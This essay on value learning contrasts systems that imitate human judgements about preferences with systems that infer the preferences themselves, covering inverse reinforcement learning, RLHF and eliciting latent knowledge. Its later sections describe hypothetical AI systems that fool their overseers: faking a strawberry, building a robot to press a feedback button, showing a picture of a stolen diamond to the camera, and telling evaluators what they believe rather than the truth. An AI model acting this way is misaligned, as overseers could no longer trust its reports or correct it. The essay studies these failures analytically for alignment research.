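# Predicting what humans say about human preferences versus inferring the preferences

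## Value learning and the data it learns from

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want from data about them, without anyone writing it all down. The data can be things people do, choices they make between options, or things they say. Interest in the problem comes largely from AI safety researchers, who worry that a capable system will pursue its goal exactly as its programmers specified it, and that the specification will leave out much of what the programmers care about.

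Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable machine whose goal of curing cancer doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. He also discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser to detect positive emotion in human faces, voices and body language, then build a system that acts to produce as much of that emotion as possible. A world full of animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser would score highest under this goal, an objection Hibbard later accepted. One could require that the emotions come from real humans, then forbid drugging those humans, and so on. Soares objects that each fix blocks only one way of getting a high score, while the system continues to maximise the score.

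Much simpler programs already find solutions that nobody thought to rule out. In a 2002 experiment that Soares recounts, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and recombines candidate designs) to develop an oscillating circuit on real hardware. The search instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines.

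Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video either, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Soares suggests the same indirect approach for values: give the system outcomes with ratings attached, and let it generalise. But the labels don't determine what the system will learn from them. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier trained to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographers took the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and the pictures without tanks on a sunny one. The classifier did very well, even on pictures held back from training, but failed on new ones because it had been sorting by brightness.

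### From rewards to behaviour and back

Most of the technical work on value learning borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The basic object in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. For example, a woman travelling to work is always in some *state* (at home, at the bus stop, in the rain) and has some *actions* open to her (walk, cycle, wait). Each action leads to the next state with a certain probability, since the bus may or may not come. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so once she is at the stop, how she got there doesn't affect whether the bus comes. The description also includes a reward function and a discount factor, which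 makes later rewards count for less.

A *reward function* assigns each state or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The commuter's might subtract one point for every minute of travel and twenty for arriving soaked. A *policy* specifies what an agent would do in each situation, either as a single fixed action or as probabilities over actions. The commuter's policy is to cycle when it is dry, take the bus when it rains, and cycle seven mornings out of ten in drizzle.

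Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It works very well when someone can state the reward. In chess, the standard example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs trained only on this reward by playing against themselves surpass the best human players. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, two tasks for which no such rule is available. Value learning therefore often has to work in the opposite direction, inferring what people want from what they do.

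Inferring preferences from what people say and do requires an extra assumption, called a *behavioural model*, about how wants and beliefs lead to words and actions. When a friend orders the soup and you conclude that she likes soup, you are assuming that people order what they like and that she read the menu. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that no method can infer wants from behaviour without such a model. The simplest model assumes that behaviour is optimal. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option. In between, she errs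 mostly when the options are close in Q.

The preferences an observer infers from someone's behaviour depend on the behavioural model the observer assumes. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller choosing between two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if she catches every connection. If she sometimes misses connections, she may sensibly take the direct train. An observer who assumes she never misses one will have to conclude that she dislikes changing trains or does not mind arriving late, but an observer who allows for missed connections need not conclude either.

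A *training loss* is a number that measures how badly a system's outputs fit the data. Training adjusts the system to reduce that number. For example, a weather forecaster's training loss could be a fine she pays after each forecast, which is small if she gave a high probability to what happened and large if she gave it a low one.

### Actions, comparisons and statements

Suppose the data are a log of the commuter's journeys, recording each state she was in and the action she took there. *Imitation learning* fits a policy directly to the log, predicting the action from the state. Rawat and Rust point out that it does not assume the actions were good. The policy will therefore also learn her mistakes, such as a wrong turning she takes every Tuesday.

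*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the same log to infer a reward function that would have produced those journeys under the behavioural model. An ordinary reinforcement learner can then train on that reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

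The main reason to infer a reward rather than copy behaviour is that circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018), who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An ant trained with an imitation method failed completely, while one that could use an inferred reward developed a new crawling gait. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past purchases give little evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences behind the purchases and used them to compute the effects of tax rates the country had not tried, including effects on people's welfare, which cannot be computed from a summary of past behaviour alone.

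Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives another, more ambitious reason to infer preferences in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), which is that imitation can at best match human performance. A system with a reward function that captured what humans care about could do better for them than they could do for themselves. This raises the standard the inferred reward has to meet. Skalse and Abate note that whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones matters a great deal when IRL is used to find out what someone wants, but hardly matters when it is used only for imitation, so long as the preferences help with that.

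*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several drawbacks of using actions as data, though: good demonstrations are not always available, a system that learns from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a driver who speeds may still want a self-driving car that keeps to the limit.

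Comparisons between outcomes avoid some of these problems, because a person can judge a thing without being able to do it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) asks readers to compare two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Neither poem is correct in the way an answer to "who is the president?" can be, but most readers will prefer one. *Preference learning* fits a reward function to such comparisons, or to ratings. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) presents it as a replacement for setting the learning goal by hand. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a neural network called a reward model learns to score responses in line with the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains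 the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Lambert notes that this is closely related to IRL, although the RLHF literature rarely mentions it.

People also state their preferences, as when the commuter says that she hates getting wet. A reward function scores outcomes, so it doesn't directly assign a reward to a sentence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" as a choice from all the things the speaker could have said, and links each possible sentence to the robot movements that fit it. The value of saying a sentence is then the average reward of those movements. If a person approximately maximises reward and picks this sentence, her choice is evidence that dry routes are better.

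The same approach applies to behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping had the higher reward. Shoes lined up neatly by a front door are also evidence, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them. Each inference depends on what the person's options were, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky when the options are implicit, because the designers may get them wrong.

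### The Bradley–Terry formula

Preference learning usually relies on a behavioural model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two outcomes. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of three points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, with β equal to 1.

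The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

The example started with rewards and calculated a probability, but in practice the rewards are fitted to people's choices. Suppose 100 readers compare two poems and 73 choose the first. The loss is lowest when the gap in reward is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. That gap is the number that makes the formula match the choices, which are all that anyone observed. Kaufmann and colleagues write that RLHF does not assume access to a reward, only to an "oracle", in practice a human labeller, whose answers give hints about it. They call the fitted function a surrogate for the true reward,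 and practitioners tacitly assume that both would lead to the same best policy.

How much the choices reveal depends on what else one assumes. With β back in the formula, a careful judge with a mild preference produces the same 73 choices in 100 as a careless judge with a strong one. The usual method also assumes that the reward is fixed and the comparisons are independent, but Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples.

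Inferring rewards from actions has a similar difficulty. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wanted. The commuter's walk to the bus stop would score highly because she often walks there. If the bus route moved one street over, this reward would still predict that she walks to the old stop, whereas a reward for getting to work would predict that she walks to the new one. Observing her before and after the move would help. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, but their proof assumes the behavioural model is known.

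When readers compare poems, it may not matter much what the fitted number stands for, since their preferences are more or less what one wanted to know. It matters more when labellers compare two replies to a stranger's medical question. Suppose 73 in 100 prefer reply A because it sounds confident, although only reply B would have helped. Preference learning will put A one point above B. That score describes the labellers accurately but is wrong about what the patient wanted, and the training loss does not penalize this error. The labellers were supplying an *interpretation*, a human judgement about what someone (oneself included) wants, believes or intends. A system that learns from interpretations might learn to imitate the judges or to model the wants they are judging.

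## Predicting what people say about preferences and inferring the preferences

Let θ be what a person wants and x the situation she is in. A judge, who may be a stranger, a paid labeller or the person herself, knows only part of x, which we call the judge's evidence, e. The judge uses e to reach a judgement J, such as "she wants a coffee".

An *imitator* learns P(J | x), the probability of each judgement in each situation. When it has to say what she wants, it gives the judgement it expects, and when it has to act for her, it acts as if that judgement were true. Nothing in the formula stands for her wants. A *modeller* does have a term for them. It works with P(J | θ, e), the probability that a judge with this evidence would reach this judgement if her wants were θ. This is a behavioural model, applied to the act of judging. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the wants themselves:

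P(θ | J, e) ∝ P(J | θ, e) · P(θ).

Here P(θ) is the probability of those wants before the judge spoke. The modeller acts on θ, or on the full distribution over θ if the judgement leaves several possibilities open.

A modeller can also work out what an imitator would say, by averaging over everything the person might want and the judge might have seen:

P(J | x) = Σ P(J | θ, e) · P(θ, e | x).

Even an exact prediction of what people would say about someone's preferences isn't enough to infer the preferences themselves. For example, nine in ten onlookers might say that a woman wants a coffee because she does, or because she happens to be standing under a sign for coffee.

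Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), said in a conversation with Rohin Shah that to work out what people are trying to do, we need to work out how they are trying to do it. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) describes predicting what people say about their preferences and inferring those preferences as two different games. In the first, the AI assumes that something generated its training data and tries to copy the generator. In the second, it assumes that the data came from an agent who knows the true reward, and it tries to recover that reward. The Alignment Research Center draws a similar distinction between a "human simulator" and a "direct translator", two kinds of system that answer questions about the world.

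### Alice and the closed café

Alice walks to a café at a quarter past three, not knowing that it closed at three. She tries the door, finds it locked and goes home. Ben, who runs the barber's shop opposite, sees her come and go, but a parked van hides the door from him. He knows the café's hours and assumes everyone else does too, so he concludes that she felt like a walk.

A system that copies Alice's actions learns that she walks to the café at a quarter past three. A robot that ran her errands on this basis would go there even if the café were locked, and it would have no information about whether she goes for the coffee or the exercise.

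The imitator predicts that Ben will say Alice felt like a walk. If it plans her next afternoon, it will send her round the park. Better information about Alice would not help. Even if the imitator and the modeller both had video of her trying the door handle, the imitator should still predict "a walk", because Ben never saw her try it.

The modeller can use the video, since people who only want a walk don't usually try café doors. It can also give little weight to what Ben says because, given what he knew and could see, he would have said "a walk" whether or not she wanted coffee. She probably wanted a coffee and thought the café was open. If so, it would help to tell her the hours or suggest somewhere else.

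A modeller can still infer the wrong preference. The closed café example comes from Steinhardt and Evans's work on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. In their version, the method assumes that people have full knowledge of their situation, so it infers a preference for something like going for a walk. Ben made the same mistake, but the modeller's could be corrected with better assumptions about what Alice knew. The imitator predicted Ben accurately, so it has no prediction error to correct.

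*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's preferences and beliefs together. In one example, a character on a small grid map takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The route is best explained by his wanting noodles if he strongly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles either way if he didn't believe it was open. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain the route, some suggested, unprompted, that he was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café.

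The same reasoning can reveal a preference for something that never appears in the scene. In an example from *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), a hungry student can see a Korean food truck. He walks round a wall, finds a Lebanese truck there, and comes back to eat Korean food. The model infers that he likes Mexican food best and went to see whether the Mexican truck had come. A system that copied his actions would bring him Korean food every time.

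### Where the two agree and where they part

If Ben had seen the handle and known that Alice was unaware of the closing time, he would have said "coffee", and the imitator and the modeller would have agreed. They agree whenever the judge can be relied on to say what the person wants, which requires the judge to have the relevant evidence, reason well from it and report honestly. Many everyday judgements are probably like this. If Alice is soaked and shivering, nearly everyone will correctly say that she wants to get dry.

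Predicting what people say about their preferences differs from inferring those preferences when something other than θ determines the judgement. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the evaluation a person gives from the one she would intend if she noticed everything relevant to it. When evaluators differ in what they pay attention to, the reward the Bradley–Terry formula recovers can be wrong even with unlimited data, because more comparisons only make the estimate of the given judgements more precise.

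Even people who know someone well can often be wrong about what that person wants. When patients can no longer decide about their own treatment, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who were mostly relatives or others close to the patient. The surrogates correctly guessed what patients said they would want in hypothetical scenarios about 68 percent of the time, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not help. A system that predicted the surrogates' answers perfectly would therefore be wrong about nearly a third of the patients' choices.

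Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a crude rule, based on opinion surveys, that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could test both, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent, although the surrogates knew the patient and the rule relied on data about what people in general want.

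### A flattering self-report

Alice knows things about herself that Ben cannot, but she may also want to look good. Handwashing is a convenient test because observers can check what people say against what they do. In *Over-Reporting in Handwashing Self-Reports*, Contzen, De Pasquale and Mosler (2015) surveyed 554 people caring for young children in southern Ethiopia, observing each household for two and a half hours and then interviewing the carer. The carers tended to claim more handwashing than the observers saw, partly because they wanted to give a socially acceptable answer, but also because of faulty memory and discomfort at knowing they ought to wash more often than they did. Over-reporting fell when interviewers, without mentioning handwashing, asked carers to describe a routine step by step. *Do they really wash their hands?* similarly reports that, during the first peak of the COVID-19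 pandemic, a highly confidential, indirect way of asking gave a much lower rate of thorough handwashing than a direct question.

A system that predicts what people say can learn that they give one answer when asked directly and a lower one when asked indirectly. Both predictions are correct, and the system has no reason to treat either answer as the better account of what people do. A system that infers preferences has to explain both answers by the same underlying behaviour, so it needs a model of how each way of asking distorts the answer.

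Preferences are harder to check than behavior because nobody can observe them directly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The ratings were at least as strongly associated with features the questionnaire left out, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, as with text measures meant to capture the seven qualities.

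Whether people seem to know what they want depends on the measure. People who said they valued a quality did not favour answers that scored higher on the text measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when rating. Stated priorities and ratings are two kinds of judgement, and a modeller would treat both as evidence. A model that imitated the questionnaire answers would describe the same person differently from one that imitated the ratings, though each would be accurate about its own data.

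Sometimes a self-report has almost no connection to the choice it explains. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then justified the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People noticed only 9 percent of the swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Wu acknowledges that some people may have noticed a swap without saying so, but they still wrote justifications for responses they had rejected.

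In the notation above, the text on the page is part of e. If people will justify whatever the page displays, P(J | θ, e) is about the same for every θ, so the modeller learns little about θ from the justification. An imitator can predict the justification very well without learning which response the person preferred.

Predicting what people say also seems to be easier than predicting what they choose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites results for AI "twins" of individual people, built from interviews. The twins scored 0.83 on predicting answers to a general social survey and 0.66 on predicting decisions in economic games. Games may simply be harder to predict, so this is weak evidence of a gap between what people say they want and what they actually want. Still, a model that predicts survey answers well won't necessarily predict choices well.

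### A mistake that everyone shares

Asking more people would help with Ben, since someone on the other side of the van would have seen the door. It does not help when all the judges are wrong for the same reason. According to *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management*, the prevailing belief in the 1980s and early 1990s was that newborn babies' nervous systems are too immature for them to feel pain. An imitator trained on doctors' judgements from 1985 would have predicted that a baby in surgery did not need pain relief, and almost any doctor checking its answers would have approved.

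A modeller can make the same mistake with more confidence. Suppose each doctor is right four times in five and the modeller starts with even odds. One verdict moves the odds to 4 to 1. If doctors err independently, ten matching verdicts move them to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the doctors all learned the same thing at medical school, they are right or wrong together, and ten verdicts leave the odds at 4 to 1. The modeller's advantage depends on whether its error model allows for shared mistakes.

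To get from doubting the doctors to the right answer, a modeller would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the doctors' opinions. In this case, that evidence was physiological. The review *Fetal Pain* credits a 1987 paper by Anand and Hickey with helping to establish that newborns have substantial stress responses to painful procedures and do better with adequate anaesthesia. The review also notes that many clinicians who withheld pain relief cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies felt nothing. The judgement "no painkiller" could therefore come from a false belief about pain or from fear of the drug, and a modeller that confused the two would draw the wrong conclusion about what doctors thought babies wanted.

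Observers at a hospital bedside can also all miss a patient's response to a command. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* reports on 241 brain-injured patients who made no visible response to spoken commands. Brain scans or electrical recordings detected a response in 60 of them. This doesn't show what those 60 wanted, but an observer who assumed that none of the 241 could follow a command, or perhaps want anything, would have been wrong about a quarter of them.

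Train commuters in Chicago predicted that they would enjoy the journey more if they sat alone, but those who talked to a stranger reported the better journey, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*. If you ask people like these what a fellow passenger wants, they will presumably say "to be left alone", and an imitator will learn to say so too. This may depend on the place, because *Hello, stranger?* (2022) describes a later experiment near London in which commuters did expect talking to be more pleasant. The reports of a good journey are also judgements, although people made them after the experience instead of before it.

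### A want that nobody has put into words

Suppose Alice goes to the café mainly to be among people without having to talk to them. She has never thought about it that way and would say she likes the coffee, and Ben would say the same. An imitator of either will suggest a coffee machine for her kitchen. A modeller might detect that she goes on the days when she works alone, stays long after her cup is empty and never orders a takeaway. It could then infer that she wants to be around people, even though nobody's answers mention this, provided its list of possible wants includes being around people without having to talk to them.

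Suppose somebody offers her a café full of convincing artificial customers. Her past behaviour doesn't show whether that would satisfy her, because it fits a want for real company and a want for a certain kind of background noise equally well, and she has never had to choose between them. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, says that there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept to a new situation and sometimes several. Where there are several, a modeller should keep them all open, and perhaps ask her. An imitator will still produce whatever answer people seem most likely to give.

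Doctors face a version of this problem with unconscious patients who left no instructions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict which treatment the patient would choose. They accept that nobody can fully check such a prediction. The patient may never have considered the question, cannot answer it now, and may answer differently after recovering. The best available test is to compare predictions with what healthy people say about hypothetical illnesses. An early prototype by other researchers reached 70.6 percent accuracy, which is about as accurate as human surrogates. Both figures measure agreement with what people say they would choose, so they don't measure how often those people were wrong about themselves.

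Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a patient's records contain real evidence about the choice, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the system will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The second point seems right to me for any system that gives only an answer. A modeller could at least report that P(θ | J, e) barely differed from P(θ), so the doctors would know they were looking at a population average.

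### Copying verdicts and copying concepts

"Imitating human interpretation" can mean copying people's verdicts or copying the concepts they use to reach them. The modeller in the café story rejects Ben's verdict, but it uses his concepts when it concludes that Alice wanted a coffee and mistakenly believed the café was open. Ben would probably have said the same thing if he had had a better view. The failure at issue here is copying the verdicts, and a modeller may well need the concepts.

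The essay *the artificial intentional stance* argues that an AI has to learn these concepts from people. The "intentional stance" is Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A system built only to predict accurately wouldn't necessarily describe Alice in terms of wants and mistakes, and with enough computing power it might predict her better by tracking her cells. Limiting its computing power wouldn't guarantee that it used human concepts either, since people's own psychological theories have changed over history. The system also needs human concepts for things other than Alice. To understand that she wants to go to a café, it needs some notion of a café as a place where a person can get a drink.

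The two kinds of copying are hard to separate in practice because researchers often use people's verdicts to test whether a system has the concepts. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) presents a model that infers a character's goals and beliefs from its movements, then rates statements about what the character believes. The model matched human onlookers' ratings much better than simpler alternatives, which is good evidence that people reason with something like beliefs and goals. But because the test compares the model with onlookers, the model would score lower for being right where they were wrong.

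Evans and colleagues tested their modeller in the same way, assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar scenes. That assumption seems reasonable for a map with a few restaurants. They also listed finding a standard other than human inferences to evaluate such systems as a priority for later work.

### Neighbouring failures

A system that copies people's actions fails differently from one that copies their judgments about what someone values, and sometimes fails worse. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across many imagined circumstances, and a system that copied or extrapolated his actions would keep supplying him with cigarettes. People who know something about addiction may well say that he doesn't value smoking.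 A system that imitated their judgments would repeat this insight without having inferred anything about Bob.

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, means telling the questioner what he wants to hear. We can distinguish it from the imitator's failure by changing the questioner's opinion while keeping Alice's situation the same. A flatterer's answer will change with the questioner's opinion, but an imitator of Ben will still say "a walk". Wu's experiments on fifteen language models separate yielding to pressure from accepting a false claim about which of two responses the model chose. When the experimenter calmly credited the model with the opposite choice, nine of the fifteen accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time. When the experimenter named the choice correctly but pressed the model to abandon it, the median model gave way in 91.4 percent of trials. Flattery and the imitator's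 failure overlap when the judge whom an imitator predicts is also the questioner, because an accurate imitator will flatter a judge who prefers answers that agree with him.

A system will seize control of the feedback channel only if it acts to obtain good feedback. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* imagines an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal, while a woman watches and presses a button whenever she sees one there. The AI might make a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool her, which would satisfy her judgement but not the request, as one would expect from an imitator with the power to act. Or it might build a small robot to press the button, which would record a judgement she never made. A second person with an override button might catch either trick, but the AI could try to fool or bypass that person too. A modeller that cared about the strawberry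 would gain nothing by pressing the button, because a press it caused itself is not evidence of a strawberry.

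## Why training on human answers can favour predicting the answers

Developers who train a system on people's judgements usually want a modeller, or at least a system that tells the truth. The argument that they may get an imitator instead has four premises:

1. Training pushes a system towards the answers that people gave.
2. Some of those answers are wrong in predictable ways, and copying such errors fits the data better than correcting them.
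3. Where people's answers are all correct, copying people and telling the truth fit equally well, so something other than fit decides which of them the system learns.
4. A capable system has to predict people anyway, so copying them may take less learning than telling the truth.

The first premise describes how the training methods in the opening section work. The other three need arguing for.

### The best fit to human examples

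Steiner came to the argument through a design in which an AI learns to predict the world from unlabelled data, while a classifier learns from people's examples which situations are good. The AI then acts to bring about whatever the classifier rates highly. He hoped the classifier would rate situations as people intended if the same concepts were simple for it and for them. You could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses with some gestures and broken Latin, but explaining potassium-40 would take long lessons, even though it isn't very complicated physically. If horses were also simple for an AI to learn and potassium-40 hard, a few examples might be enough to teach it what people meant.

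But a bias towards simple rules won't stop the classifier from learning an unwanted rule if that rule reliably fits the data better. Steiner noticed that the rule "the things the humans would give as examples" fits people's examples better than any other. Because people make mistakes, this rule can differ from the one they meant.

Suppose Ben, the barber opposite the café, records whether each of 1,000 visitors wanted a coffee or a walk. On 40 visits, the café is shut but the parked van hides the door, so Ben writes "a walk" for someone who wanted coffee. A system that always reports what the visitor wanted will match at most 960 of his records. An imitator that has learned how the van affects what Ben writes can match all 1,000.

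Random errors give the imitator no such advantage. Suppose Ben judges every visitor correctly, but his pen slips on 4 percent of the records. Nothing about a visit shows whether the pen slipped, so the imitator's best prediction is always the correct answer, and it too would match about 960 of 1,000 records on average. If it made random errors at the same rate, it would match only about 923 (0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.923).

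*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its setting, an agent scores a point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The paper calls the evaluator's mistakes learnable if, somewhere in training, the agent's best guess about what the evaluator believes differs from its best guess about the truth. If the mistakes are learnable, every agent that scores as well as possible will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. The theorem covers only those agents, though, and a real system might score 960.

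Whether training favours predicting the answers depends partly on how hard the errors are to learn. Most learning methods somewhat favour simple rules, and one way to weigh simplicity against fit is to count bits, the yes-or-no choices it takes to write something down. Reproducing Ben's records with the truthful rule requires a list of the 40 exceptions, which takes about 240 bits. A rule about the van is worth adding if it takes fewer bits than the list. With 10,000 records and the same share of errors, the list grows to about 2,400 bits, while the rule about the van stays the same length. Neural networks don't actually count bits, but this calculation suggests that collecting more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

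Training scores only what a modeller writes. A modeller can also work out what Ben would say, so it too could match all 1,000 records by writing that instead of what the visitors wanted.

### Reusing what the system knows about people

In 2021 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center gave a second reason to expect imitation, which applies even if every label is correct. He imagined an AI that learns to do a job, such as making money, and also learns to answer questions about the world from examples that people can answer reliably. Its developers want it to report what it knows, which he called the intended policy. It may instead learn the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer will score well, usually the one a human would give. An AI that makes money among people has already had to learn to predict them, and it can use that ability to predict their answers. But it still has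 to learn to put its own knowledge into English if the job never required that.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a report on work done with Christiano, represents the two policies as short programs that differ only in their last step. Both build a model of the world and deduce what they can from it. The honest program then translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The mimicking program searches its deductions for one of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A. It can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it. If the translation takes 10,000 bits to specify and the search takes 1,000, the mimicking program is 9,000 bits shorter, which gives it an advantage when training favours simpler programs, even if the human answers contain no mistakes.

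The gap may be smaller than this suggests. People use words to refer to things, so a good model of people already contains a lot of information about what words mean, and the honest program might be able to reuse it. *Answering questions honestly* says it is very plausible that this would close the gap. But if the AI predicts people by simulating their neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings from the simulation. And if it has a compact account of how people reason, including their mistakes, the simplest way to reuse that account is to copy the mistakes too.

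### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a scenario about physical facts. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. A predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose footage they would approve of. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One series might end with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and the real diamond gone.

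To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the picture in front of the lens. In this sense it "knows" about the trick, and this knowledge is latent because the footage doesn't reveal it. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train the reporter on cases where a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened.

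To work out what the reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "thief enters" to "diamond gone" means that the probability of the diamond being gone depends on whether a thief came in. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the others. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, giving what is there.

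A direct translator connects the two nets by finding the diamond among the predictor's points, checking whether it lies inside the vault, and setting the variable in the person's net to match. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then uses the person's net to calculate what someone who saw them would believe.

| Case | In the training set? | Diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
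|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | No | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout the training set, so they have the same loss. If the labellers made even a few predictable mistakes, the human simulator would have the lower loss. If the AI chose its actions with a human simulator's help, it would again be searching for whatever convinces people, including tricks with the camera.

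*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") stresses that the simulator reasons its way to an answer much as a person would. It needn't aim to please anyone. The difficulty is that this reasoning may be simpler than finding the right way to extract the answer from the predictor.

Friedl and colleagues prove a second theorem about this case. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Then the same policies are best in training whether the reward is for true answers or for answers the evaluator believes. A training method that doesn't favour any one agent among those that do equally well in training may produce an agent that gives true answers or one that gives answers the evaluator believes. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and the result depends largely on the assumption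 that the method has no such bias. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, and the remaining dispute is about which ones.

### Four proposed fixes

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it would produce a bad reporter. One such world is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that world is. The counterexamples below therefore show only that a fix can fail, not that it usually would.

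**More careful labels.** A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage himself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would now get the label wrong. But a reporter that reasoned like a person who had checked all 100 would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training a network may remain a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that explains it to people. In that case, the vault's AI would still know things its labellers don't.

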